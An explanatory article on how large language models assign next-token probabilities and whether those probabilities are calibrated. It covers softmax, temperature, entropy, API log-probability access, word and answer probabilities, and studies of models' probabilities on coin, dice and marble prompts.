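# Calibration of next-token probabilities in large language models on predictable prompts

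## How a language model assigns probabilities to the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. This next-token probability depends on all the text before the token. The probability spreads over many tokens after an uncertain prompt such as "The story begins with", but a single token, " Paris", may take nearly all of it after a predictable one such as "The capital of France is" (both examples are from Aboulalaâ (2026), *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Probabilities are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain (*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, 2025).

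Researchers often use next-token probabilities to judge how far to trust a model's answer. Whether this is justified depends on what those probabilities represent.

### Tokens and context

A token is a word or part of a word, often including the space before it, so the token in the example is " Paris", with a space, and "Paris" without one is usually a different token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that most English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but this varies a lot by language. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits uncommon ones. In extreme cases it falls back on single characters or bytes, according to the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*.

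Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before they train the model. The vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 entries. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on web text. At each step, the model therefore assigns probabilities to about a hundred thousand short strings, not directly to whole sentences or claims.

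The context is the text before the next token. In a chat product, it includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), which come before the user's text and can run to thousands of tokens. A model that receives five words through a chat window therefore predicts from a different context than a bare model given the same five words.

To generate longer text, a program picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again, repeating this for each new token. Given the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model puts high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the context, it puts high probability on "Darwin". The probability of this two-token answer is the product of the two probabilities. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" then has 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.89.

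### From scores to probabilities

The network condenses the context into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It also stores a vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the context vector by the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the results (some models also add a constant for each token). This score is the token's logit. A logit can be negative or greater than 1, and the logits need not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities.

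A function called softmax converts them. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The capital of France is", and that their logits are 12, 7 and 6. The exponentials of these logits add up to about 164,255. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the token's probability, shown in the fourth column below.

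| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 12 | 162,755 | 0.991 | 0.883 |
| " a" | 7 | 1,097 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| " the" | 6 | 403 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

The other two tokens are also grammatical, since the sentence could continue with "a city of two million people" or "the largest city in the country".

The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. Adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing, and because " Paris" leads " a" by 5, it is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable. The size of the vocabulary also matters. If the toy model had a vocabulary as large as OLMo's and each of the other 100,275 tokens had a logit of 0, each would have a negligible probability, but together they would have 38 percent, and " Paris" would drop to about 0.62. With logits of −10, they would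 together have about 0.003 percent. A model that assigns one token a probability of 0.99 has therefore assigned almost every other token a logit far below that token's.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, because an exponential is always greater than zero and so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability. Software that prints 1.0 has rounded the value. The top token's probability falls short of 1 by the sum of all the other tokens' probabilities, which is about 0.009 in the example. A program that drew tokens at random with these probabilities would therefore write something other than " Paris" about nine times in a thousand.

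Drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities is called sampling. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. Both methods start from the same probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, stresses that computing these probabilities involves no chance under controlled conditions.

The last column of the table comes from a setting called temperature. The program divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

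pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 2 the logits become 6, 3.5 and 3, the gaps between them halve, and the probability of " Paris" falls from 0.991 to about 0.88. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps and raise the top token's probability, which approaches 1 as T approaches 0. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding or something close to it.

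A temperature of 1 does not change the model's probabilities. According to Aboulalaâ, that is the default in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while DeepSeek reports using 0.6 in its web interface. At 0.6, the probability of " Paris" in the invented example is 0.9997. Temperature does not affect the ranking of the tokens or anything the network computed about France, yet the probability of " Paris" has been 0.88, 0.991 and 0.9997 at different temperatures. At most one of these can match how often " Paris" actually comes next, so a figure for a model's confidence means little without the temperature used.

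### Log loss and entropy

Two quantities built from these probabilities come up constantly in work on calibration. Log loss scores a prediction against the token that came next in a real text. For one token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and for a text of N tokens it is the average:

log loss = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(tokenₙ | everything before it)

In the example, with natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.009 if the next token is " Paris", 5.01 if it is " a", and 6.01 if it is " the". The loss for the unexpected " a" is more than 500 times the loss for the expected " Paris". Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a model that gave a token zero probability would have an infinite loss if that token came next.

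Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, the three terms are 0.009, 0.033 and 0.015, which add up to about 0.057, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The two unlikely tokens contribute more than four-fifths of this total. At temperature 2, the entropy rises to about 0.44.

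Entropy can be computed from the model's output alone, but log loss also requires the actual next token. Entropy is the average log loss the model would have if tokens occurred at exactly the rates it assigns them. If a model's distributions have low entropy but its log loss is high, it is concentrating probability on the wrong tokens.

Scheibner and colleagues computed average entropy and log loss for four models on web text. For three of the models, the two averages agreed closely once the context was long. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, entropy was systematically lower than log loss, so its distributions were on average more concentrated than the text justified. Agreement would follow if a model closely matched the true distribution of text, but the researchers note that it could also arise in other ways. An average can also hide errors that cancel out.

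### Base models and post-trained models

The network computes logits using its parameters, which are internal numbers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. At every position, developers compute the log loss on the token that came next and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The model bases each prediction on the real text up to that point, even where its previous predictions were bad. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon played with people around 1950, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake.

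A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training objective doesn't measure whether the text is true, so predicting a false sentence that people often write lowers the loss just as well as predicting an equally common true one. A base model also doesn't necessarily follow instructions. When someone asked an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with "The small dog crossed the road," which is a reasonable continuation of the text.

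Developers therefore train base models further. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from examples of instructions followed by good responses. In preference training, it learns to favor responses that people or other models rated above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as in mathematics.

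A model trained further after pretraining, called a post-trained model, still computes logits and applies softmax, but its probabilities may no longer have the same meaning. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes pretraining as estimating a distribution, with the aim of reproducing the spread of continuations found in text. Rewarding the best response instead encourages the model to put all the probability on whichever response scores highest. In practice, developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, but how much the training distorts high probabilities has to be measured.

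### Predictable prompts

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to continue. A predictable prompt is one after which a single continuation is far more likely than all others, for any of several reasons. "The capital of France is" is predictable because of a known fact. "Once upon a" is predictable because "time" completes a set phrase. If a letter gives a booking reference as KX7042 and later asks the reader to quote "booking reference KX", then "7042" is predictable because the model can copy it from the context, even if that string has never appeared anywhere else.

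The fourth case comes from the tokenizer. *LiteToken* (2026), a paper on tokenizer design, gives the example of the fragment "includ", which generally precedes one of a few endings, such as "e", "ing", "es" and "ed". In "The price does not includ", only "e" is grammatical. A model can give that "e" a probability very close to 1, but the prediction concerns only spelling and grammar.

Near-certain predictions are common in running text. Using OLMo 2 1B on web pages, Scheibner and colleagues found that a distinct group of positions with near-zero entropy appeared as the context grew longer. They saw no sign that local spelling and grammar rules produced such a group at short context lengths. This suggests that much of the near-certainty in long documents comes from the documents themselves, such as from repeated names and copied strings, though the measurement doesn't separate these causes.

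A probability of 0.99 can appear in all four cases, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which case produced it. If the model assigns 0.99 to " Paris", a reader might be able to conclude that this token is very likely to come next in a text of this kind. Concluding that the completed sentence is true requires a further step, and concluding that the model's predictions at 0.99 are correct 99 times in 100 requires a different one.

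## How next-token probabilities are measured

Anyone with a model's weights can directly measure the probability of " Paris" after "The capital of France is". Running the model on the prompt gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including " Paris".

Software usually prints the natural logarithm of the probability, known as the log-probability or logprob. In the earlier example, " Paris" had a probability of 0.991, or a log-probability of about −0.009. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and it avoids the tiny numbers that come from multiplying hundreds of probabilities.

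A researcher who has the model's weights can also score text that the model did not write. If the researcher appends " Lyon, a city on the Rhône" to the prompt, a single run gives the probability of each appended token given everything before it. Chat interfaces generally return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a few alternatives at each position, so a continuation that the model never writes may be impossible to score.

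### Truncated distributions

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip coins, roll dice and pick Shakespeare plays, then compared the models' token probabilities with the true probabilities. Both models' APIs returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, out of a vocabulary thousands of times larger.

The cut does not alter those 20 probabilities, as long as the service applied softmax to the whole vocabulary first. It does affect any quantity that also depends on the omitted tokens, such as entropy. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, warns that some services return raw logits instead of log-probabilities. The two look similar, but a program that treats logits as log-probabilities will give meaningless results.

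To get a distribution that adds up to 1, Toney-Wails and Wails added a catch-all entry, "other", and gave it whatever probability the 20 tokens left over. Suppose the leftover is 0.02. As a single entry it contributes −0.02 × log 0.02, or about 0.08, to the entropy. If 1,000 tokens actually share it equally, they contribute about 0.22. In general, the calculation misses

missing entropy = m × H(rest)

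where m is the leftover probability and H(rest) is the entropy of the distribution within it. This amount is never negative, so entropy computed with an "other" entry is usually a slight underestimate. Toney-Wails and Wails give a second reason for the underestimate: an answer can run over several tokens, and the interface lists alternatives only along the path that the model took, not for the answers it could have given instead.

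*HALT* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations from log-probabilities, ignores the probability outside the top 20 tokens and divides the 20 probabilities by their sum before computing entropy. The top 20 tokens held 95 to 99.7 percent of the probability across 12 models, so the effect on entropy is probably modest. The same rescaling would be a bad way to measure top-token confidence, because it would raise a probability of 0.90 to 0.947 if the top 20 held only 95 percent.

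Truncation hardly matters on a predictable prompt. In the " Paris" example, the combined probability of the omitted tokens can't exceed 0.009. To test the effect of truncation on other prompts, Sneiderman ran four open models, requested far more log-probabilities than an API returns, and then discarded all but the top few. On four-choice questions, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was the same with 5 tokens as with 99,000. In 140 open-ended completions, the usual limit of 20 tokens cut off more than 1 percent of the probability at about one position in five.

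Results for multiple-choice questions depend on whether probabilities are rescaled over the answer letters. Suppose a model gives "A" 0.30, the other letters 0.10 together, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Rescaling raises the probability of "A" from 0.30 to 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requested probabilities for 200 tokens at each position. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the list contained every valid letter in only 78.6 percent of cases. The missing letters had negligible probability, and rescaling had a larger effect than truncating the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses rating digits instead of letters, gives each missing digit the smallest listed probability. Giving missing digits practically zero instead changed the study's summary scores by less than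 0.004.

### Access in late 2026

Several leading models no longer return log-probabilities. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states that they are available only when "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Requests may also fail on models that accept them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token but that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when asked for two.

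Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, with a guide titled *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, and learned that the 3.X models no longer provide them, by design (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

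According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface for using Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. DeepSeek still returned 20 log-probabilities per token position when Toney-Wails and Wails tested it in 2025.

When an interface doesn't return probabilities, outsiders have to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each reply appears. If the model reasons before it answers, the count measures how often it reaches each answer after reasoning, which is not the next-token probability after the prompt.

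### From tokens to words

A token often includes the space before its word, so a prompt should normally not end with a space. If it ends with "France is ", including the final space, the model has to continue with "Paris" or another token that lacks a leading space, a combination that rarely occurs in its training text.

A token also doesn't show where a word ends. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " matron" is the probability of " mat" times that of "ron" following it. It can therefore never exceed the probability of " mat", even though "matron" is the more plausible word in this sentence.

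Suppose the token " mat" has a probability of 0.30 and the token "ron" then has a probability of 0.80. Multiplying token probabilities gives 0.30 for the word "mat" and 0.24 for "matron", but the 0.24 is part of the 0.30, so 0.06 remains for "mat" as a whole word. Oh and Schuler prove that this double counting can make word probabilities add up to more than 1.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction at about the same time:

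p(word) = p(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts here)

The numerator excludes cases where the word continues, as "mat" does in "matron". The denominator accounts for the chance that the previous word hasn't ended. If that word has certainly ended, the corrected probability of "mat" is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. The correction needs only next-token distributions, but it sums the probabilities of all tokens that can start a word, so 20 log-probabilities may not be enough.

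The rule for identifying the start of a new word matters a lot at the end of a sentence. After "The capital of France is Paris", the next token may well be a full stop, which has no leading space. A program that starts a new word only at a space would treat "Paris." as a longer word and give "Paris" too low a probability. Pimentel and Meister point out that researchers who treat punctuation as a word boundary must include it in the set of tokens that can follow a finished word.

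They also repeated two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, using the corrected word probabilities. The measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Different token sequences can also spell the same word. A model could write " Paris" as " Par" followed by "is", and softmax gives this sequence some probability. The exact probability of a word is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way throughout the training text, so the other sequences should usually have little probability.

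Some researchers avoid these complications by scoring only the first token of each word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) did this in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, which compares Pythia, a family of open models, with people who supplied the next word for 3,085 sentence openings. Jacobs and Grobol justify the shortcut partly by noting that about half of the people's responses were single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

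For the other half, the first piece can begin several different words. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", Pythia 2.8B ranked " h" third. That may be the start of "hive", the top human response, but it could also be the start of "house" or any other word the model might spell out from the same letter. The first piece's probability is therefore an upper limit on the probability of the whole word in that segmentation.

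Sampling whole words avoids counting different segmentations of the same word separately. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) had models generate enough tokens to include a word boundary, joined the tokens, kept the first complete word, and counted how often each word appeared across samples.

Sampling is imprecise for probabilities near 1. Ilia and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2 but only 40 from the larger BLOOM and from ChatGPT, to limit costs. If all 40 samples are "Paris", the true probability could still be as low as 0.93 at the 95 percent confidence level. If all 1,000 are "Paris", that lower limit rises to 0.997. Forty samples are enough to show that a continuation is likely, but not to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.999.

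### From strings to answers

When someone asks "What is the capital of France?", a chat model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these replies have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.18. The model's top-token confidence is then only about 0.55, although it answers Paris 98 percent of the time. To get the probability of an answer, a researcher has to add up all the replies that express it:

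P(answer) = Σ P(reply), over all complete replies that give that answer

The replies have to be complete because the opening "Paris" could also continue as "Paris, Texas".

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes next-token calibration as meaningful when the whole response is a single token, as in true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. A prompt can bring other questions closer to that case by asking for only the answer. Toney-Wails and Wails ended every prompt with "Respond only with the result" because any other text would have affected the token probabilities.

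Without such a restriction, a reply can usually be phrased in too many ways to list. Researchers can instead sample replies and group those that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, one measure built on this idea, is the entropy of the distribution over meanings instead of strings. It depends on which replies are treated as equivalent. A rule that separates "Paris" from "Paris, France" will make the model look less certain than one that merges them.

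### Combining the probabilities of several tokens

Each token in a multi-token answer has its own probability, and researchers combine these probabilities in different ways. Suppose a model writes a surname in three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99. The first token is uncertain, but once it is written, the other two are nearly certain.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.84 |
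| Arithmetic mean | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.60 |
| First token only | 0.60 |

Only the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence. But the product falls as answers get longer. Fifty tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.61. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n probabilities. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) defends it as the only rule that keeps answers of different lengths comparable. Comparability may make it a useful score, but it isn't the probability of any event. In the example, it gives 0.84 for a name that the model would write only 59 times in 100.

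The rule for combining token probabilities has a large effect on measured calibration. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports that the combining rule changed calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29 on four-choice questions, while truncation changed it by at most 0.00006. Sneiderman compared the five rules in the table and reports the same range, but the two sources appear to describe the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In a separate test on questions of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* reports that taking the minimum token probability made conventional language models look under-confident, with calibration errors as high as 0.567.

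Researchers also have to decide which tokens to include. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) examines mathematics questions for which models write out their working. Using the probabilities of the full generated text gave a lower calibration error than using only the final answer's probabilities for every pair of model and dataset, though the confidence intervals overlapped in some cases. One plausible reason is that the working usually determines the answer before the model states it. The answer's tokens would then have probabilities near 1 whether the working is right or wrong, and any uncertainty would appear in the probabilities of earlier tokens.

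### Precision and repeated runs

Near-certain probabilities are sensitive to rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a probability of 0.999 stored in this format becomes exactly 1. Storing log-probabilities helps because the format is much finer near zero, but the logits may already contain rounding errors. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and changing the gap between two logits by 0.125 changes the ratio of their probabilities by about 13 percent. When the top token has a probability of 0.99, a change of this size barely affects that probability but changes the remaining 0.01 by more than 10 percent of its value.

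For predictions like these, the remaining probability, 1 − p, is often more informative than p itself. Toney-Wails and Wails report a mean probability of 1.0 for DeepSeek-Chat's answer to "Flip a coin" and an entropy of 0.00011 bits. That entropy corresponds to about a six-in-a-million chance of a different answer, which is lost when p is rounded to 1.0.

Repeated runs can also give slightly different probabilities. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a different total, and a service that processes many users' requests together may not always use the same order. There is little evidence on how large this effect is in commercial services. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user on OpenAI's forum called the returned values "flaky" and "quantized" (moving in steps) but gave no measurements.

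The probabilities a service reports may also differ from those it uses to sample answers. Toney-Wails and Wails averaged five runs for each prompt. DeepSeek-Chat answered "4" in all five runs of a die-rolling prompt, yet the mean probability they list is 0.3. If the service had sampled its answers with probabilities averaging 0.3, five answers of "4" would occur at most about once in 400 sets of five runs. One possible explanation is that the service samples at a lower temperature than it uses to report probabilities.

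### Confidence that a model states in words

A model can also state its confidence in text, for example by writing "I'm 95 percent sure". The model generates "95" like any other token, and that token has its own probability. Softmax does not link the stated number to the probability of " Paris".

A model's next-token probabilities can differ widely from the probabilities it writes in its answers without either being wrong. A model asked to flip a coin could give "Heads" a probability near 1 and still correctly write that a fair coin lands heads half the time, because the token probability measures how likely the model is to write "Heads".

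Any chat interface can return a model's stated confidence, even one that withholds log-probabilities, and stated confidence can apply to a claim regardless of how the model phrases it. Its calibration still needs to be tested separately. If a model states its confidence before it answers, that statement becomes part of the context and can change the answer's token probabilities.

### What a report should specify

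A next-token probability is hard to interpret or reproduce without the exact model version, the temperature and the full prompt, including any system prompt, chat formatting and trailing space. A report of the probability should also state whether it refers to a token, a word or an answer. For the invented example, an adequate report would be: "Toy base model; prompt 'The capital of France is', no trailing space; temperature 1; softmax over the full vocabulary in 32-bit arithmetic; probability of the single token ' Paris' 0.991 in each of five runs."

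A report of measurements made through an API should also give the date, the number of log-probabilities returned, and how the researcher handled the leftover probability. If an answer can have several tokens or phrasings, the report should explain how the token probabilities are combined and list the phrasings counted as the same answer. For multiple-choice questions, it should state whether the researcher rescaled the probabilities over the answer letters, because the same output can give an answer a probability of 0.30 before rescaling and 0.75 after.

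## What a high next-token probability is a probability of

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a model asked about the next toss gives "heads" a probability of 0.99. That is far too high as an estimate of how the coin will land, but close to ideal for a system that has to name one side. It might also match how often people write "heads" after such a prompt, which depends on writers' habits as well as on coins.

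Wagner and Abend use separate terms for these three quantities. The completion distribution describes how often each continuation follows the prompt in text. The event distribution describes how likely each outcome is in the world. The response distribution describes what a system should answer when someone wants the best single response. When the three differ, no single set of next-token probabilities can match them all.

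The best single response to the coin question is "heads" every time. A guesser who always says heads is right 60 percent of the time, while one who says heads at random 60 percent of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of cases. In general, if the likelier side has probability p, naming it every time succeeds with probability p, and matching the coin's odds succeeds with probability

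p² + (1 − p)²

which is smaller than p whenever p lies between 0.5 and 1. If only right answers count, the model should put all its probability on heads. A response at 1.0 can therefore be right as a choice and wrong as an estimate of the event.

This result depends on the scoring rule. Under log loss, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.85 on this coin, because its loss is large on the 40 percent of tosses that land tails. A model that gives heads 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.67.

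The prompt's wording also matters, even for a base model that reproduces text perfectly. If a story says that Ann watched the coin land, and witnesses report what they see, "heads" should follow about 60 percent of the time. If the story says that Ann knows about the coin's bend but has not seen the toss, and asks for her best guess, nearly all sensible writers will put "heads". Wagner and Abend point out that a distribution concentrated on one answer may accurately reflect the text in such a case.

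They apply the same reasoning to grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should divide its probability among "are", "is" and other words roughly in proportion to how often writers use them. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the model should answer "are" almost every time. Even a perfect model would therefore give "are" different probabilities after the two prompts, though some researchers have treated such a gap as a defect.

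### From a high probability to a true answer

For "Paris is the capital of", the three distributions agree. Writers usually continue with "France", France is the right country, and "France" is the best answer to the corresponding question. Cases like this make it tempting to reason that a high probability means the model is confident that its answer is true. That inference needs four premises:

1. The probability belongs to a claim, and not just to a spelling or a set phrase.
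2. What people write about the subject reflects how things are.
3. The probability rises and falls in proportion to the chance that the answer is right.
4. Only information that bears on the answer affects the probability.

All four premises are plausible for "France". The "e" that completes "includ" fails at least one, because it doesn't make a claim. Even when all four hold, only a count of right and wrong answers can show whether 0.99 means "99 percent sure".

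### Likely text that is false

People rarely mention what everyone knows, so writing can give a distorted picture of the world even when every sentence is true. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana". They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colors, and compared the ratings with text. In Google Books, a color word came before the object's name in an average of 5.6 percent of mentions for objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and 20.3 percent for objects that come in any color, such as shirts.

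Small models reproduced the distortion. GPT-2 identified the typical color of about 40 percent of the single-color objects and RoBERTa about 43 percent, close to the 44 percent Paik and colleagues got by counting word pairs in books. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), RoBERTa ranked "green" first after the prompt "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color".

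Larger models mostly overcame the problem. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82 percent on single-color objects and Google's PaLM 540B scored 81 percent. So bananas are a poor example of what large models get wrong today, although they still show how text and fact can differ. Liu and colleagues suggest the word "most" may have helped, because writers who mention an unusual color seldom say most such objects have it. A good model could give "green" a high probability in a sentence about someone buying bananas and "yellow" a high probability after "most bananas are", and be right about the text both times.

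A popular saying can be predictable even when it is false. After "You can't teach an old dog new", the token " tricks" is highly predictable, although old dogs can learn new tricks. A high probability for the saying also doesn't show how a model will answer a question about dogs. On a multiple-choice question about whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose the true answer.

That question comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions designed to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements with a high likelihood in the training text. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model copied a common falsehood. The researchers wrote 380 of the questions after seeing how a particular model answered earlier ones, and they acknowledge that a model may fail some for other reasons, such as unusual syntax.

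Wagner and Abend consider a chat model that reproduces the spread of public opinion. In their example, based on a survey of American adults, 80 percent of respondents say that the Earth is round, 10 percent say that it is flat, and 10 percent say that they aren't sure. A model with these probabilities would imitate a random respondent very well, but it would tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

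### Marbles in a bag

Questions about chance are useful tests because the prompt can determine the correct probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used a sentence in which Tommy blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply its color. "Red" should get just over 50 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

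The researchers produced 165,000 marble prompts by varying the sentence, the numbers, the colors and their order. One smaller set of prompts used short stories, such as lightning striking a tree in a grove of spruce and cedar, and another used draws of a whole number from a stated range. The researchers tested base and post-trained versions of eight open models, along with four OpenAI models. For each option, they added up the probabilities of common variants, such as "red" and "Red" with and without a leading space.

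The base models gave the two colors a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54 and the rest to other words, so the main comparison covers post-trained models. Lovering and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match. On the marble prompts, the 12 post-trained models averaged between 0.30 and 0.55. Random probabilities scored 0.27, and a rule that always gave 0.7 to the more numerous color scored 0.15.

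Much of the error came from the names of the colors and their order in the prompt, neither of which changes what is in the bag. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, including the 50 in which the bag held more white marbles than purple. When white came first, it favored the more numerous color in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3.1 8B often favored the color listed second. These results violate the premise that only relevant information affects the probability.

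The errors also correlated with how common the numbers are in text. The researchers counted each number in Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, because they could not inspect the models' training data. Base models tended to make larger errors when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 on the marble prompts. For OpenAI's post-trained models the correlations were negative, from −0.40 to −0.61, and the study doesn't explain the reversal.

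*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, Kensho, tested several later models on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the color listed first. GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2, so a newer version of a model can have a different pattern of errors. The follow-up tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and it predates the GPT-6 models.

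GPT-5.2's pattern violates only the premise about proportion. It always favored the more likely color, but it committed to that color in much the same way whether the bag held 98 marbles of one color and 99 of the other, or 1 and 99.

### Coins, dice and cards

Toney-Wails and Wails relied on odds that the model had already learned. They ran each of ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", five times unchanged and five times with a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. The table gives the mean probability of the answer for three of the prompts.

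| Prompt | Correct probability | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, fair or random | DeepSeek-Chat, plain | DeepSeek-Chat, fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |

Both models answered "Heads" in all ten runs of the coin prompt and "4" in all ten runs of the die prompt. DeepSeek-Chat drew the seven of hearts in eight of ten runs, and GPT-4.1 drew the queen of hearts in six. Asking for a random card made GPT-4.1's answer less predictable and DeepSeek-Chat's more predictable, though five runs per version is a small sample. The GPT-4.1 figures are more reliable because DeepSeek-Chat's reported probabilities for the die don't fit its answers.

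Every answer was a possible outcome, and in separate conversations both models correctly described the odds. GPT-4.1's probability of 0.96 for "4" is therefore not evidence that the model represents dice as loaded.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared a model's ability to sample from a distribution with its ability to describe one. In 200 separate calls, they told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. When asked in one call to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

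Jang and colleagues summarize such errors with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Always answering A when the target is 70/30 in favor of A gives a distance of (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when GPT-4o sampled one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

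GPT-4o also favored certain numbers when the prompt stated no target. It returned 42 in 78 percent of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent of calls.

A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. On some targets the top two logits differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split requires a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be about 14/0.85, or nearly 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

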